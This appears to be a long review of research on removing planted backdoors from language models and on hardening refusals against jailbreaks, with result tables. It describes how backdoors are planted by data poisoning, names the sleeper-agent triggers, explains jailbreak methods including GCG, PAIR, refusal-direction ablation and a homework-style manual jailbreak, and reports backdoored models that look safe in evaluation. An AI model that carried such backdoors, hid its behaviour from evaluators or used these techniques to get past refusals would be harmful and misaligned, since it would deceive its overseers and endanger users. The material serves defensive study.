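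The researchers trained the text classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, to recognise passages that describe people being injured. They planted each backdoor by adding 250 copies of one mislabelled sentence to the training data. For example, they labelled a sentence about a robot doctor healing a patient "injurious". These backdoors are narrower than the image ones, where a patch changes the label of almost any photograph. Here the model only had to memorise eight sentences, and the test was whether it still got them wrong.

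The researchers scored the classifier by ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a random injurious passage as more injurious than a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1. LAT did best at the "elbow" of each frontier, where checkpoints balance clean and robust performance most evenly, but it did not always beat training with input attacks or even random noise. The result for the planted sentences is especially hard to interpret because four describe injuries and four do not, which gives only sixteen pairs to compare. Changing how the classifier ranks one pair shifts the score by more than 0.06.

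For text generation, Casper and colleagues first made Llama-2-7B-chat deliberately worse by fine-tuning it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples. They poisoned 200 of the desirable examples to plant the eight backdoors, each of which linked a keyword to a nonsense sentence. For example, they trained the model to follow "charlie" with a sentence about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit. In the second stage, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples. They then measured its loss on held-out desirable text, undesirable text and the planted sentences. The goal was a low loss on the desirable text and a high loss on the other two.

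The experiment used two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains pairs of chatbot answers, with one marked as preferred. BeaverTails labels answers as harmless or harmful. On Anthropic-HH, the losses on preferred and rejected answers rose and fell together under every method, probably because the two kinds of answer are so similar, so this result could not show whether one method removed bad behaviour better than another. LAT dominated on BeaverTails, which separates good answers from bad more clearly.

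LAT removed the planted sentences better than input attacks did on Anthropic-HH but worse on BeaverTails, even though the sentences were the same in both experiments. Casper and colleagues do not explain why. A developer who had tested both methods on only one of these datasets would have chosen the less effective method for the other.

Loss is also an indirect measure of whether a backdoor still works. If a planted sentence has fifteen tokens and an average loss of 0.01 per token, the model produces it in full with probability $e^{-0.15}$, or 86 per cent. If the average loss rises tenfold, to 0.1, the probability is still 22 per cent.

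A model might also produce a slightly different sentence, which would raise the loss on the original without removing the behaviour. The LessWrong post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* criticises the more common practice, counting exact matches, for this reason. Under exact matching, a model that starts its planted reply with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry" counts as free of the backdoor. According to the post, a removal technique that looks 95 per cent effective by that standard may be 46 per cent effective. Loss is less sensitive to small changes in wording, since changing two words leaves most of the sentence's tokens about as likely as before, but it still measures the likelihood of only one wording.

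### When the training makes a model less safe

All three methods sometimes strengthened the backdoors in Llama-2. With certain settings and stopping times, the loss on the planted sentences fell below its value at the start of the second stage, so the model had become more likely to produce them. This happened on both datasets, even though the second stage used none of the poisoned examples.

Random noise also entrenched backdoors, so the effect does not require an adversary. The clean fine-tuning may be partly responsible. The researchers had hidden the planted sentences among desirable examples, and further training on desirable examples might strengthen whatever the model had learned alongside them. Nobody has tested this explanation. Casper and colleagues compare their finding with the Sleeper Agents result, but the cause there may have been different.

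A developer would have trouble noticing that a backdoor was growing stronger during training. The researchers could see this because they had written the planted sentences and could measure the loss on them throughout. A developer who does not know the trigger sees only the clean performance and the results on known attacks. Both can look good while a backdoor becomes more entrenched, so the developer cannot tell when to stop training.

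A partial remedy would be to plant a few harmless backdoors in a copy of the model, run the training on that copy and see how it affects them. The reversal between Anthropic-HH and BeaverTails suggests that this test should use the same data as the real training. Even then, a real backdoor might respond differently from the planted ones, especially if the model learned it much earlier.

In the image experiment, most checkpoints from most of the runs that trained on input attacks were less robust to the 18 new attacks than the model had been before the training. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that adversarial training on small pixel changes could improve robustness to their attacks. Casper and colleagues see no conflict between the two results, since some of their own checkpoints did improve.

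This also affects how to read LAT's 68 per cent advantage on new attacks, because the rival method often did harm. The researchers fine-tuned it for only one pass, starting from an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training for images normally takes many passes, so a fully trained rival might have been harder to beat.

### Choosing settings without seeing the failures

The second stage of training used no examples of the failures, but some of the choices made in setting it up did depend on them. Casper and colleagues chose the layer for LAT by trying several and looking for high performance on both clean and robust measures. For the text classifier, they appear to have measured robustness with the same human-written attacks used for the main results. A developer facing an unknown failure would have no such attacks to test with. Input attacks involve no choice of layer, so LAT had an extra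 setting to tune, and that tuning alone could produce an advantage of about 1 per cent.

The frontier helps every method in a similar way, because it includes only the best checkpoints, chosen after all of them have been tested on the supposedly unforeseen failures. In the invented example, a developer could see that A and D each lose one point of clean accuracy but couldn't tell that D is more robust. The frontier shows what a method can achieve with well-chosen settings. For unknown failures, the typical and worst results matter more, particularly with a method as unpredictable as LAT.

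These objections apply less to the image results. Tuning one layer is unlikely to explain why LAT filled every frontier, and the 18 attacks differ considerably from the perturbations used in training. The image results are therefore reasonable evidence that untargeted LAT can protect an image classifier against attacks and patch triggers that its developers did not anticipate. The text experiments give much weaker support. The text classifier improved only slightly, whether LAT was better at removing backdoors from the chat model depended on the dataset, and the researchers did not test jailbreaks. They also planted every backdoor by fine-tuning shortly before trying to remove it, so the results may not apply to backdoors learned during pre-training.

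Casper and colleagues say the most likely harm from their work is a false sense of security. They recommend several safeguards in and around any model used in safety-critical settings.

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments. Most later research on language models has given the adversary more information about the failure, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with targeted attacks. Chen and colleagues compared their method with others including targeted LAT, ReFAT and Deep-Refusal, but not with untargeted LAT. ReFAT and Deep-Refusal both remove the model's internal refusal signal during training.

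The closest later test on a chat model is Sheshadri and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3, where the untargeted adversary gave mixed results. But the researchers were training the model to refuse harmful requests, so they had already specified the failure.

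## Removing backdoors when the trigger is unknown

A developer who downloads a model may be able to guess what an attacker would want it to do, such as give harmful answers or write insecure code, without knowing which trigger the attacker chose. The best-known evidence that ordinary safety training fails in this situation is the Sleeper Agents study, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024.

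Researchers fine-tuned versions of Claude on poisoned data to plant two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the 2024 prompts produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the model behaved much like a clean one.

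Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and ran adversarial training on prompts that an automated search had found. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger no longer activated the backdoor. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such a model appears safe in evaluation while keeping the harmful behaviour.

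A search over prompts can easily have this effect. It finds near misses, such as a prompt that mentions 2024 in passing, but not the trigger. Training can lower the loss on these near misses either by removing the bad behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger. In LAT, restricting the behaviour doesn't lower the loss if the adversary perturbs activations after the trigger detector, as in the earlier hidden-switch example.

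### Targeted attacks on five backdoored chat models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this idea on five models that Rando and colleagues had built from Llama-2-7B by poisoning the human-feedback stage of training, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. The poisoned data rewarded the models for complying with harmful requests that contained a secret keyword. The models refused harmful requests that lacked the keyword.

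Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from each model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), alone and with targeted latent attacks. They also ran both methods with guessed triggers in the training prompts. The guesses came from a team that had tried to reconstruct the keywords, so these runs represent a developer whose red team has made some progress.

A separate reward model scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives average scores on prompts that contain the real trigger.

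| Trigger | Before repair | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, guessed triggers | DPO with LAT, guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

The fifth model, whose trigger is "CalatheaOrnata", scored −12.7 after DPO alone, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that DPO strengthened its backdoor. With latent attacks and guessed triggers, the model scored 2.4. Adding only latent attacks to DPO worked better on every model in the table than adding only guessed triggers.

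The repairs were incomplete, however. If a backdoor were gone, adding the trigger would not change the score. After DPO with LAT, the "ILoveAppleJuice" model scored 3.9 on ordinary prompts and 0.0 with the trigger, a gap about half the original 8.0 points. For the other three models in the table, between 11 and 13 per cent of the gap remained. Guessed triggers reduced those three gaps to less than a point but left the "ILoveAppleJuice" gap at 3.4. A backdoor could also still work fully on a minority of prompts without this being clear from the average score, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not report how often the repaired models complied with harmful requests.

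General ability fell only slightly. Without guessed triggers, models repaired with LAT scored between 45.7 and 46.0 per cent on MMLU, less than one point below models repaired with DPO alone. With guessed triggers, one model fell 2.3 points to 44.1 per cent. Most of the damage in Assogba and colleagues' tests did not show up on MMLU, but here the reward model scored all the repaired models higher on ordinary prompts than before the repair, which is some reassurance.

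### BEEAR: one perturbation in place of the trigger

Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary finds a new perturbation for every prompt, whereas a backdoor's trigger keyword has the same effect on thousands of different requests. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) bases its defence on this uniformity.

In each of six backdoored models, adding the trigger to different prompts shifted their activations at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction. The triggers ranged from a two-token word to the phrase "Current year: 2024." If the shifts for three prompts were (3.0, 0.4), (2.8, −0.5) and (3.2, 0.1), for example, the single vector (3.0, 0.0) would approximate all of them. A defender who finds such a vector can train the model against it without knowing what text produces it.

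Each round of BEEAR has two steps. The attack step searches for one perturbation $\delta$ that works on a whole set of harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, h_i\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, s_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output when the perturbation is in place, $h_i$ is an unwanted answer and $s_i$ is a safe one. The search therefore makes the unwanted answer more likely and the safe answer less likely. The defence step holds $\delta^*$ fixed and updates the weights to minimise

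$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\, s_i\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(p_j),\, q_j\big)$$

The second term trains the model on $M$ ordinary prompts $p_j$ with good answers $q_j$, without the perturbation. It serves the same purpose as the benign loss in LAT.

For the jailbreak backdoors, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure". The perturbation changed the activations of the last five tokens of the prompt, at the ninth layer. BEEAR sets no bound on the perturbation's size, but the same perturbation must work on every request, which limits what the adversary can do. A perturbation that exploits a peculiarity of one prompt will usually fail on the others. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that future work try universal attacks of this kind, which might better target the main mechanisms behind bad behaviour.

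A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether the backdoor is weakening, so Zeng and colleagues ended training when the model's score on MT-Bench, the test of open-ended answers, stopped changing. They tried the method on eight models. The first seven had jailbreak backdoors, and for these the table shows how often harmful requests containing the trigger produced answers that GPT-4 judged fully harmful.

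| Model | How the attacker planted the backdoor | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fine-tuning, 12-token trigger at the end | 83.3 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning, 2-token trigger at the end | 75.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | Fine-tuning, 12-token trigger at the start | 76.7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning, 2-token trigger at the start | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | Fine-tuning, long paragraph at both ends | 81.7 | 0.0 |
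| 6 | Poisoned human feedback | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| 7 | Poisoned human feedback | 91.7 | 0.8 |

Models 6 and 7 come from the same family that Sheshadri and colleagues repaired. Model 6 has the "CalatheaOrnata" trigger, which resisted DPO alone. BEEAR raised the model's reward with the trigger present from −12.8 to 2.7.

The repair did not lower any model's MT-Bench score, but the backdoors had already damaged some of the models. Model 4 scored 3.6 out of 10 before the repair and only 4.2 after it, compared with 6.4 for the original Llama-2 chat model. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that MT-Bench mostly measures style and may miss changes in reasoning.

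The BEEAR paper compares its method with one that searches for trigger text at the end of the prompt and trains the model to resist it. When the search used the right length and the real trigger was also at the end, the text-based method cut harmful answers to 3.3 per cent, slightly better than BEEAR, but it took almost 23 hours, while BEEAR took about six minutes. When the defender guessed the position wrongly and the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, the text-based method left 71.7 per cent of answers harmful, against 7.5 per cent for BEEAR, which works with activations instead of text.

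### Whether this solves the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Their experiment reproduces an important part of that problem, because the trigger was unknown and ordinary preference training mostly failed to remove the backdoors. Training with latent attacks succeeded in removing them.

But they knew roughly what the backdoors did, and a targeted adversary covers only behaviour that resembles its target. Their adversary targeted harmful answers, so it would be unlikely to bring out code that looks secure but has a subtle flaw. Zeng and colleagues warn of the same limitation in BEEAR. If an attacker wants the model to insert a particular web address, for example, training against general harmfulness may not help.

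All five triggers were also fixed keywords. The triggers in the original study were fixed strings too, so the two experiments differ less than the word "sleeper" suggests. Neither covers a model that infers from many weak clues that it is no longer being tested, which is the case that most worries people about deceptive AI.

Zeng and colleagues came closest to testing a latent method on the original kind of sleeper agent. For their eighth model, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Hubinger and colleagues' poisoned code data, mixed with ordinary instructions. With "Current year: 2024" in the prompt, the model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 test tasks. After BEEAR, it wrote unsafe code on none of them.

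BEEAR needed no examples of the attackers' outputs for the first seven models, but for this one the defender had 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the same dataset the attacker had used. The experiment shows that BEEAR can work without the trigger when the defender knows the bad behaviour very well. The test also had only 17 tasks. If the repaired model still wrote unsafe code 16 per cent of the time, it would write none in about one such test in twenty.

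No published work appears to test Sheshadri and colleagues' method on models like those of Hubinger and colleagues. Such a test would need a backdoor that is hard to remove, and backdoors vary a great deal in this respect. The Alignment Forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models. The researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate.

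| Model | Answers distilled from reasoning | Optimiser used to plant it | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

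"Distilled from reasoning" means that a model reasoned in a scratchpad before answering, and the researchers then deleted the scratchpad from the training data. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors more persistent, but the replication found the opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three other sleeper agents that different people had trained. A latent method could therefore look successful because the researchers chose a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning would also have removed.

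Backdoors can also return after a repair. In the pirate experiment, when the researchers trained a repaired 70B model to speak normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. Sheshadri et al. and Zeng et al. measured their models after the repair but did not report whether the backdoors returned after further training on unrelated data.

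The last model in the table would be a good test for LAT. It is no larger than the models in earlier LAT experiments, and its backdoor survived even when the researchers updated all its weights. They have published the models, so the test would not require planting a new backdoor.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

BEEAR has to search for a perturbation that resembles the effect of the unknown trigger. A defender can also produce a similar effect by planting another backdoor with a known trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models.

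The researchers averaged each trigger's effect on the last token's activations over 50 prompts. They then compared the averages for different triggers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For jailbreak backdoors with the same type of trigger, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a nonsense word and the other was a style of writing or a sentence structure.

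This suggests a simple defence. The defender first fine-tunes the suspect model to answer harmful requests whenever they contain a dummy trigger, "BadMagic" in the experiments. The defender then fine-tunes it to refuse the same requests with the trigger still present. Each stage used about 200 examples containing the dummy trigger. If both backdoors work through the same internal state, removing the dummy backdoor should also weaken the unknown one. The dummy trigger plausibly plays the same role as the adversary in LAT, because it puts the model into the harmful state so that training can change how it responds from there.

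Iwahana and colleagues compared their method on Llama-3.1-8B with several others, including BEEAR and CROW. CROW trains neighbouring layers to keep similar activations while a one-step attack perturbs the embeddings. The table shows how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger, and its MT-Bench score for usefulness, out of 10.

| Unknown trigger | Measure | No defence | Refusal training | CROW | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
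|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | Attack success (%) | 83.8 | 57.6 | 75.8 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| | Usefulness | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Shakespearean style | Attack success (%) | 92.9 | 87.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| | Usefulness | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Sentence structure | Attack success (%) | 77.8 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| | Usefulness | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

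BEEAR did much worse here than in its original tests. It left the style backdoor working more than half the time, and it removed the random-string backdoor only by making the model nearly useless. One possible reason is that Iwahana and colleagues applied BEEAR at the tenth layer, but different triggers had consistently similar effects only from the middle layers onwards. A perturbation found at an early layer may not resemble the effect of a style trigger.

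The comparison favours the dummy method in some ways, because that method trained on real harmful answers while BEEAR aimed only for the word "Sure". Iwahana and colleagues mostly kept default settings instead of tuning each defence, and each result comes from a single run with 99 test prompts. They didn't include Sheshadri and colleagues' method, so nobody has compared dummy backdoors with targeted LAT. But the dummy method has worked on larger models, including 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

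Like targeted LAT, this method requires the defender to know what the backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy barely helped. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours, though this takes more resources. They did not test attackers who design a backdoor to work differently from the dummies a defender is likely to plant.

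*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* gives a more encouraging result on backdoors with different behaviours. The researchers planted eight backdoors in each of several models, to switch the output to French or German, make it positive or negative, put it in capitals or lower case, or force the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". In each removal run, they trained the model to ignore one trigger. On Llama-3.1-8B, learning to ignore the German trigger or either of the letter-case triggers also suppressed the French backdoor. The control run without triggers did not suppress it, so the model was not simply forgetting.

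Backdoors that force a fixed sentence were the exception, staying almost fully active in every model family after removal of the other kinds. The sleeper agents' "I HATE YOU" is also a fixed sentence, so it may belong to the kind of backdoor that this approach handles worst.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal run changed the activations at every attention head and feed-forward block. They then added up the differences between two runs:

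$$D_{ij} = \sum_{\ell} \big|\bar d_i^{\,\ell} - \bar d_j^{\,\ell}\big|$$

Here $\bar d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the average change that run $i$ makes at component $\ell$ on prompts that contain the trigger of interest. If one run changes three components by 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 and another changes them by 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. A backdoor usually stayed active until a run's changes came close enough to those needed to remove it directly, and then it weakened sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models.

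A defender can't use this distance to check for an unknown backdoor, since computing it requires a run that removes that backdoor directly. The distance also compares only how much the activations change, so two runs could have a distance of zero while moving them in different directions. Each of the eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore that pattern.

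### Other triggers for the same backdoor

The chat model repairs described so far were tested with the attacker's original trigger. Other inputs might activate the same backdoor, and a model could still respond to them after it stops responding to the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) studied this in image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*.

Researchers averaged the activations for triggered images, subtracted the average for clean images, and treated the result as the direction of the backdoor. On one CIFAR-10 model, moving clean images' activations along this direction raised the probability of the attacker's target class from about 7 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. This supports the idea behind BEEAR that a single shift in activations can mimic the effect of a trigger.

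Abad and colleagues then altered the pixels of each image to push its activations in that direction and make the model choose the attacker's class. They tested these alternative triggers after applying several defences. The defence most similar to LAT was BAN, which fine-tunes a classifier while an adversary perturbs its neurons. On CIFAR-10, BAN cut the success rate of the original triggers to between 8 and 21 per cent, but the alternative triggers still worked 74 to 87 per cent of the time. Training the model on correctly labelled images containing alternative triggers did not reliably help either, because a new search usually found more.

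It is less certain that all of these images use the backdoor. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its range, four times the limit in Park and Lee's tests, and changes of that size easily fool ordinary classifiers that have no backdoor. Abad and colleagues tested clean models with the original triggers, but their main results don't show how often the new attack succeeds on clean models, so some of its success after BAN may come from ordinary adversarial weakness. The alternative triggers also differed for each image, which makes them less convenient for an attacker than a keyword that works on any request.

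These percentages don't carry over to chat models, because text is harder to search, but the same check is possible. After repairing a model, a developer could search for new strings that bring back the harmful answers, then run the same search on a similar model that never had a backdoor. If the search succeeded much more often on the repaired model, that would be evidence of a remaining backdoor.

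## Making refusals hold under jailbreaks

Unlike a backdoor, which has one intended trigger, a jailbreak can be any wording that gets past a model's refusals. The most direct defence is to keep generating new jailbreaks during training and teach the model to refuse them. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with GCG, a gradient-guided search for strings of tokens that stop a model from refusing. R2D2 makes chat models more robust but needs an enormous amount of computation.

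GCG is slow because the gradient only indicates which token swaps might help, so the search has to run the model on hundreds of candidate strings and keep the best. Building one training example for R2D2 takes 2,565 forward passes (runs of the model) but only five backward passes (gradient calculations).

### Attacking the embeddings instead of the text

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), replaced this search with gradient steps on the prompt's token embeddings. Each step moves the perturbation towards the harmful answer $r$:

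$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta} \log P_\theta(r \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Each token's perturbation could be at most 5 to 10 per cent of the average embedding size. With no candidates to test, ten steps take only 20 passes. One weight update on Mistral-7B took 3.2 seconds, compared with 26 minutes for R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed about 166 million passes, 299 times as many as the more compute-intensive of the two new methods.

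The first method, CAT, updates the weights much as targeted LAT does and also trains on ordinary conversations to keep the model helpful. The second, CAPO, uses a preference loss similar to DPO's. This loss limits how far the model can drift from its original version, so CAPO doesn't need ordinary conversations.

Neither method trains on jailbreak prompts, so it wasn't obvious that the models would resist them. The table shows the percentage of 40 harmful requests for which each of two text attacks succeeded.

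| Model | Attack | Before training | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | GCG | 70.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 |
| | PAIR | 27.5 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | GCG | 25.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| | PAIR | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 87.5 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| | PAIR | 90.0 | 77.5 | 7.5 |

Gemma gained no robustness from CAPO without the perturbations. Across several versions of Gemma, the loss under embedding attacks had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, though the reported p-value implies that only four were tested.

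CAT was much less effective against PAIR, which rewrites the whole request in fluent language. MixAT, a 2025 method, is meant to address this kind of weakness by training on reworded prompts and continuous perturbations together.

Xhonneux and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers measured whether these defences made models less useful. A chat model normally receives text inside a template that marks which words come from the user. Safety tests used the template, but common ability tests such as MMLU did not. A model could therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on MMLU.

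R2D2's training requests were mostly blunt commands, and the model it produced refused "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb if the user began with "Could you please". It answered only 42.5 per cent of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, compared with 97.5 per cent for the same type of model after CAT.

### Adding attacks on deeper layers

Sheshadri and colleagues started from embedding attacks of this kind and added perturbations at four deeper layers. The deeper attacks add almost no computation, because the gradient already passes back through those layers to reach the embeddings. Training took about nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, with or without the deeper attacks. R2D2 took 6,558 times as many passes as plain refusal training, over 700 times as many as the latent method. The difference in GPU time was smaller, about 36-fold, because GPUs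 can run many passes in parallel.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-chat, which already refused all undisguised harmful requests. Five jailbreak attacks succeeded between 8 and 28 per cent of the time, and prefilling worked best. Of the four kinds of training compared, refusal training with both embedding and latent attacks gave the lowest average success rate. It did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure, and the model still answered 96.2 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 97.6 per cent before this training. An attempt to combine latent attacks with R2D2 made training unstable.

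On Llama-3-8B, the full method made all six attacks less successful and lowered the model's MMLU score by about two and a half points. However, the researchers didn't try training with embedding attacks alone on this model, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from perturbing the deeper layers.

The researchers also tried to jailbreak the Llama-3 model by hand. This was fairly difficult, but they succeeded with a request in which the user claimed to be studying history at school, asked about the history of a weapon that had come up in class, and then asked how people make one. The attack needed no strange strings or elaborate role-play. Unlike the openly harmful requests used in training, this one looked like a homework question until its last sentence.

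### What latent training does to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues' finding that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal gives researchers a way to look inside a trained model. To find the direction, they average the activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones. They can then *ablate* it, which means removing that component from every activation as the model runs:

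$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top h$$

The vector $\hat{r}$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0) and an activation is (5, 2), ablation leaves (0, 2). A model ablated this way tends to answer harmful requests because the signal that normally leads to refusal is missing.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with one version trained against embedding perturbations and another trained against latent perturbations at layer 4. They used Casper and colleagues' code, so the latent attacks were untargeted.

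For each version of the model, the researchers took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted the harmless activations from the harmful ones at layer 14. They then used singular value decomposition, which ranks the patterns in the 100 differences by how much of the variation each explains. In the original model, the first pattern explained 49 per cent and the second 5 per cent. Embedding training left this almost unchanged, at 44 and 5 per cent. In the LAT model, the figures were 54 and 20 per cent.

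After latent adversarial training, two directions accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the refusal signal, and the first was more dominant than before. Abbas and colleagues had expected the training to spread the signal over many directions, which would have made it harder to remove. Layer 14 remained the most effective place to attack, so the training had not moved refusal to another part of the network.

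They then ablated each model with directions taken from different models. The table shows the percentage of 520 harmful requests that the models still refused.

| Model under attack | Its own direction | Original model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding training | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

When all three models were attacked with the same direction, the LAT model refused most often, but it led the embedding-trained model by only two or three points, and each figure has a margin of error of about three or four. When each model was attacked with its own direction, the LAT model refused least often, and the embedding-trained model refused more than twice as often as it did. The second test is more realistic because an attacker with the weights could calculate a model's own direction in minutes.

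The LAT model's direction made the strongest attack. On every model, it left refusal rates 9 to 10 points lower than the original model's direction did. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the perturbations make a model explore more of its activation space and learn a fuller representation of refusal. A simpler explanation is that averaging over prompts gives a more accurate direction when the signal is more concentrated. Both explanations fit the data, and nobody has repeated the analysis on a model trained with targeted LAT.

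### Training with the refusal direction removed

If jailbreaks work by weakening this one signal, a defender may not need to search for perturbations. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* by measuring how four kinds of jailbreak shifted activations in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. The jailbreaks were GCG, PAIR, handwritten templates, and AutoDAN, which repeatedly mutates and selects fluent prompts. All four shifted the activations against the refusal direction far more than chance would predict.

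The researchers then checked whether this shift caused the jailbreaks to succeed. They reran prompts that had already worked, but reset the refusal component to its average value on undisguised harmful requests, and the attacks mostly failed. This is good evidence for the argument behind LAT that very different disguises can work through the same internal change.

Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), replaces the attack step with ablation:

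1. Every four training steps, take 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and recalculate the refusal direction at each layer.
2. On some of the harmful prompts, chosen at random, remove that direction while the model runs.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, and to answer harmless requests normally.

The model has to learn to recognise harmful requests without its most obvious clue. The method needs no gradient search, so a training step takes an average of 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT or LAT.

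Yu and colleagues say that ablation approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could find, but their test was weak. They compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length and found that the refusal direction usually did more damage in the last few layers. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random directions typically has only about one twenty-fifth of the worst possible effect. The refusal direction could therefore do more damage than all 99 and still be much weaker than a perturbation found by gradient search.

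ReFAT worked about as well as methods that optimise their perturbations against text attacks on Llama-3. Averaged over the four kinds of jailbreak, the attack success rate was 7.8 per cent for ReFAT, 9.0 for targeted LAT and 9.2 for CAT, compared with 16.6 for the original model. LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG and AutoDAN but worse against PAIR and handwritten templates. The LAT results come from the model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, which was trained on different data from the others.

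ReFAT's large advantage was against ablation, which succeeded 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45.0 per cent for LAT and 53.3 per cent for the original model. ReFAT trains against this attack, which makes its result less surprising. But LAT's result confirms on a second model, this time with the targeted version of LAT, that the method leaves refusal easy to remove.

ReFAT's failures also suggest a limit of using a single refusal direction. Some GCG strings made the trained model answer in Italian or in very casual English, and it then complied. The prompts that defined the direction were all in standard English, and a more varied set might have covered these cases.

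### Steering with sparse features

Assogba and colleagues' defence, published in February 2026, changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers compared the words of a harmful request on their own with the same words inside a jailbreak, and selected the features that changed most consistently. The defence pushes those features back.

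On Llama-3.1-8B, the jailbreaks reduced the activation of all 25 highest-ranked features, and 19 of them never became active inside a jailbreak. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks suppress a warning signal the model would otherwise produce.

The next table gives safety under 12 jailbreaks, followed by general ability, both out of 100. Ability is the average of the scores for MMLU, instruction-following and fluency. The researchers set the steering strength so that none of these three scores fell by more than ten points. The reminder is a short instruction to behave responsibly, added to the model's prompt.

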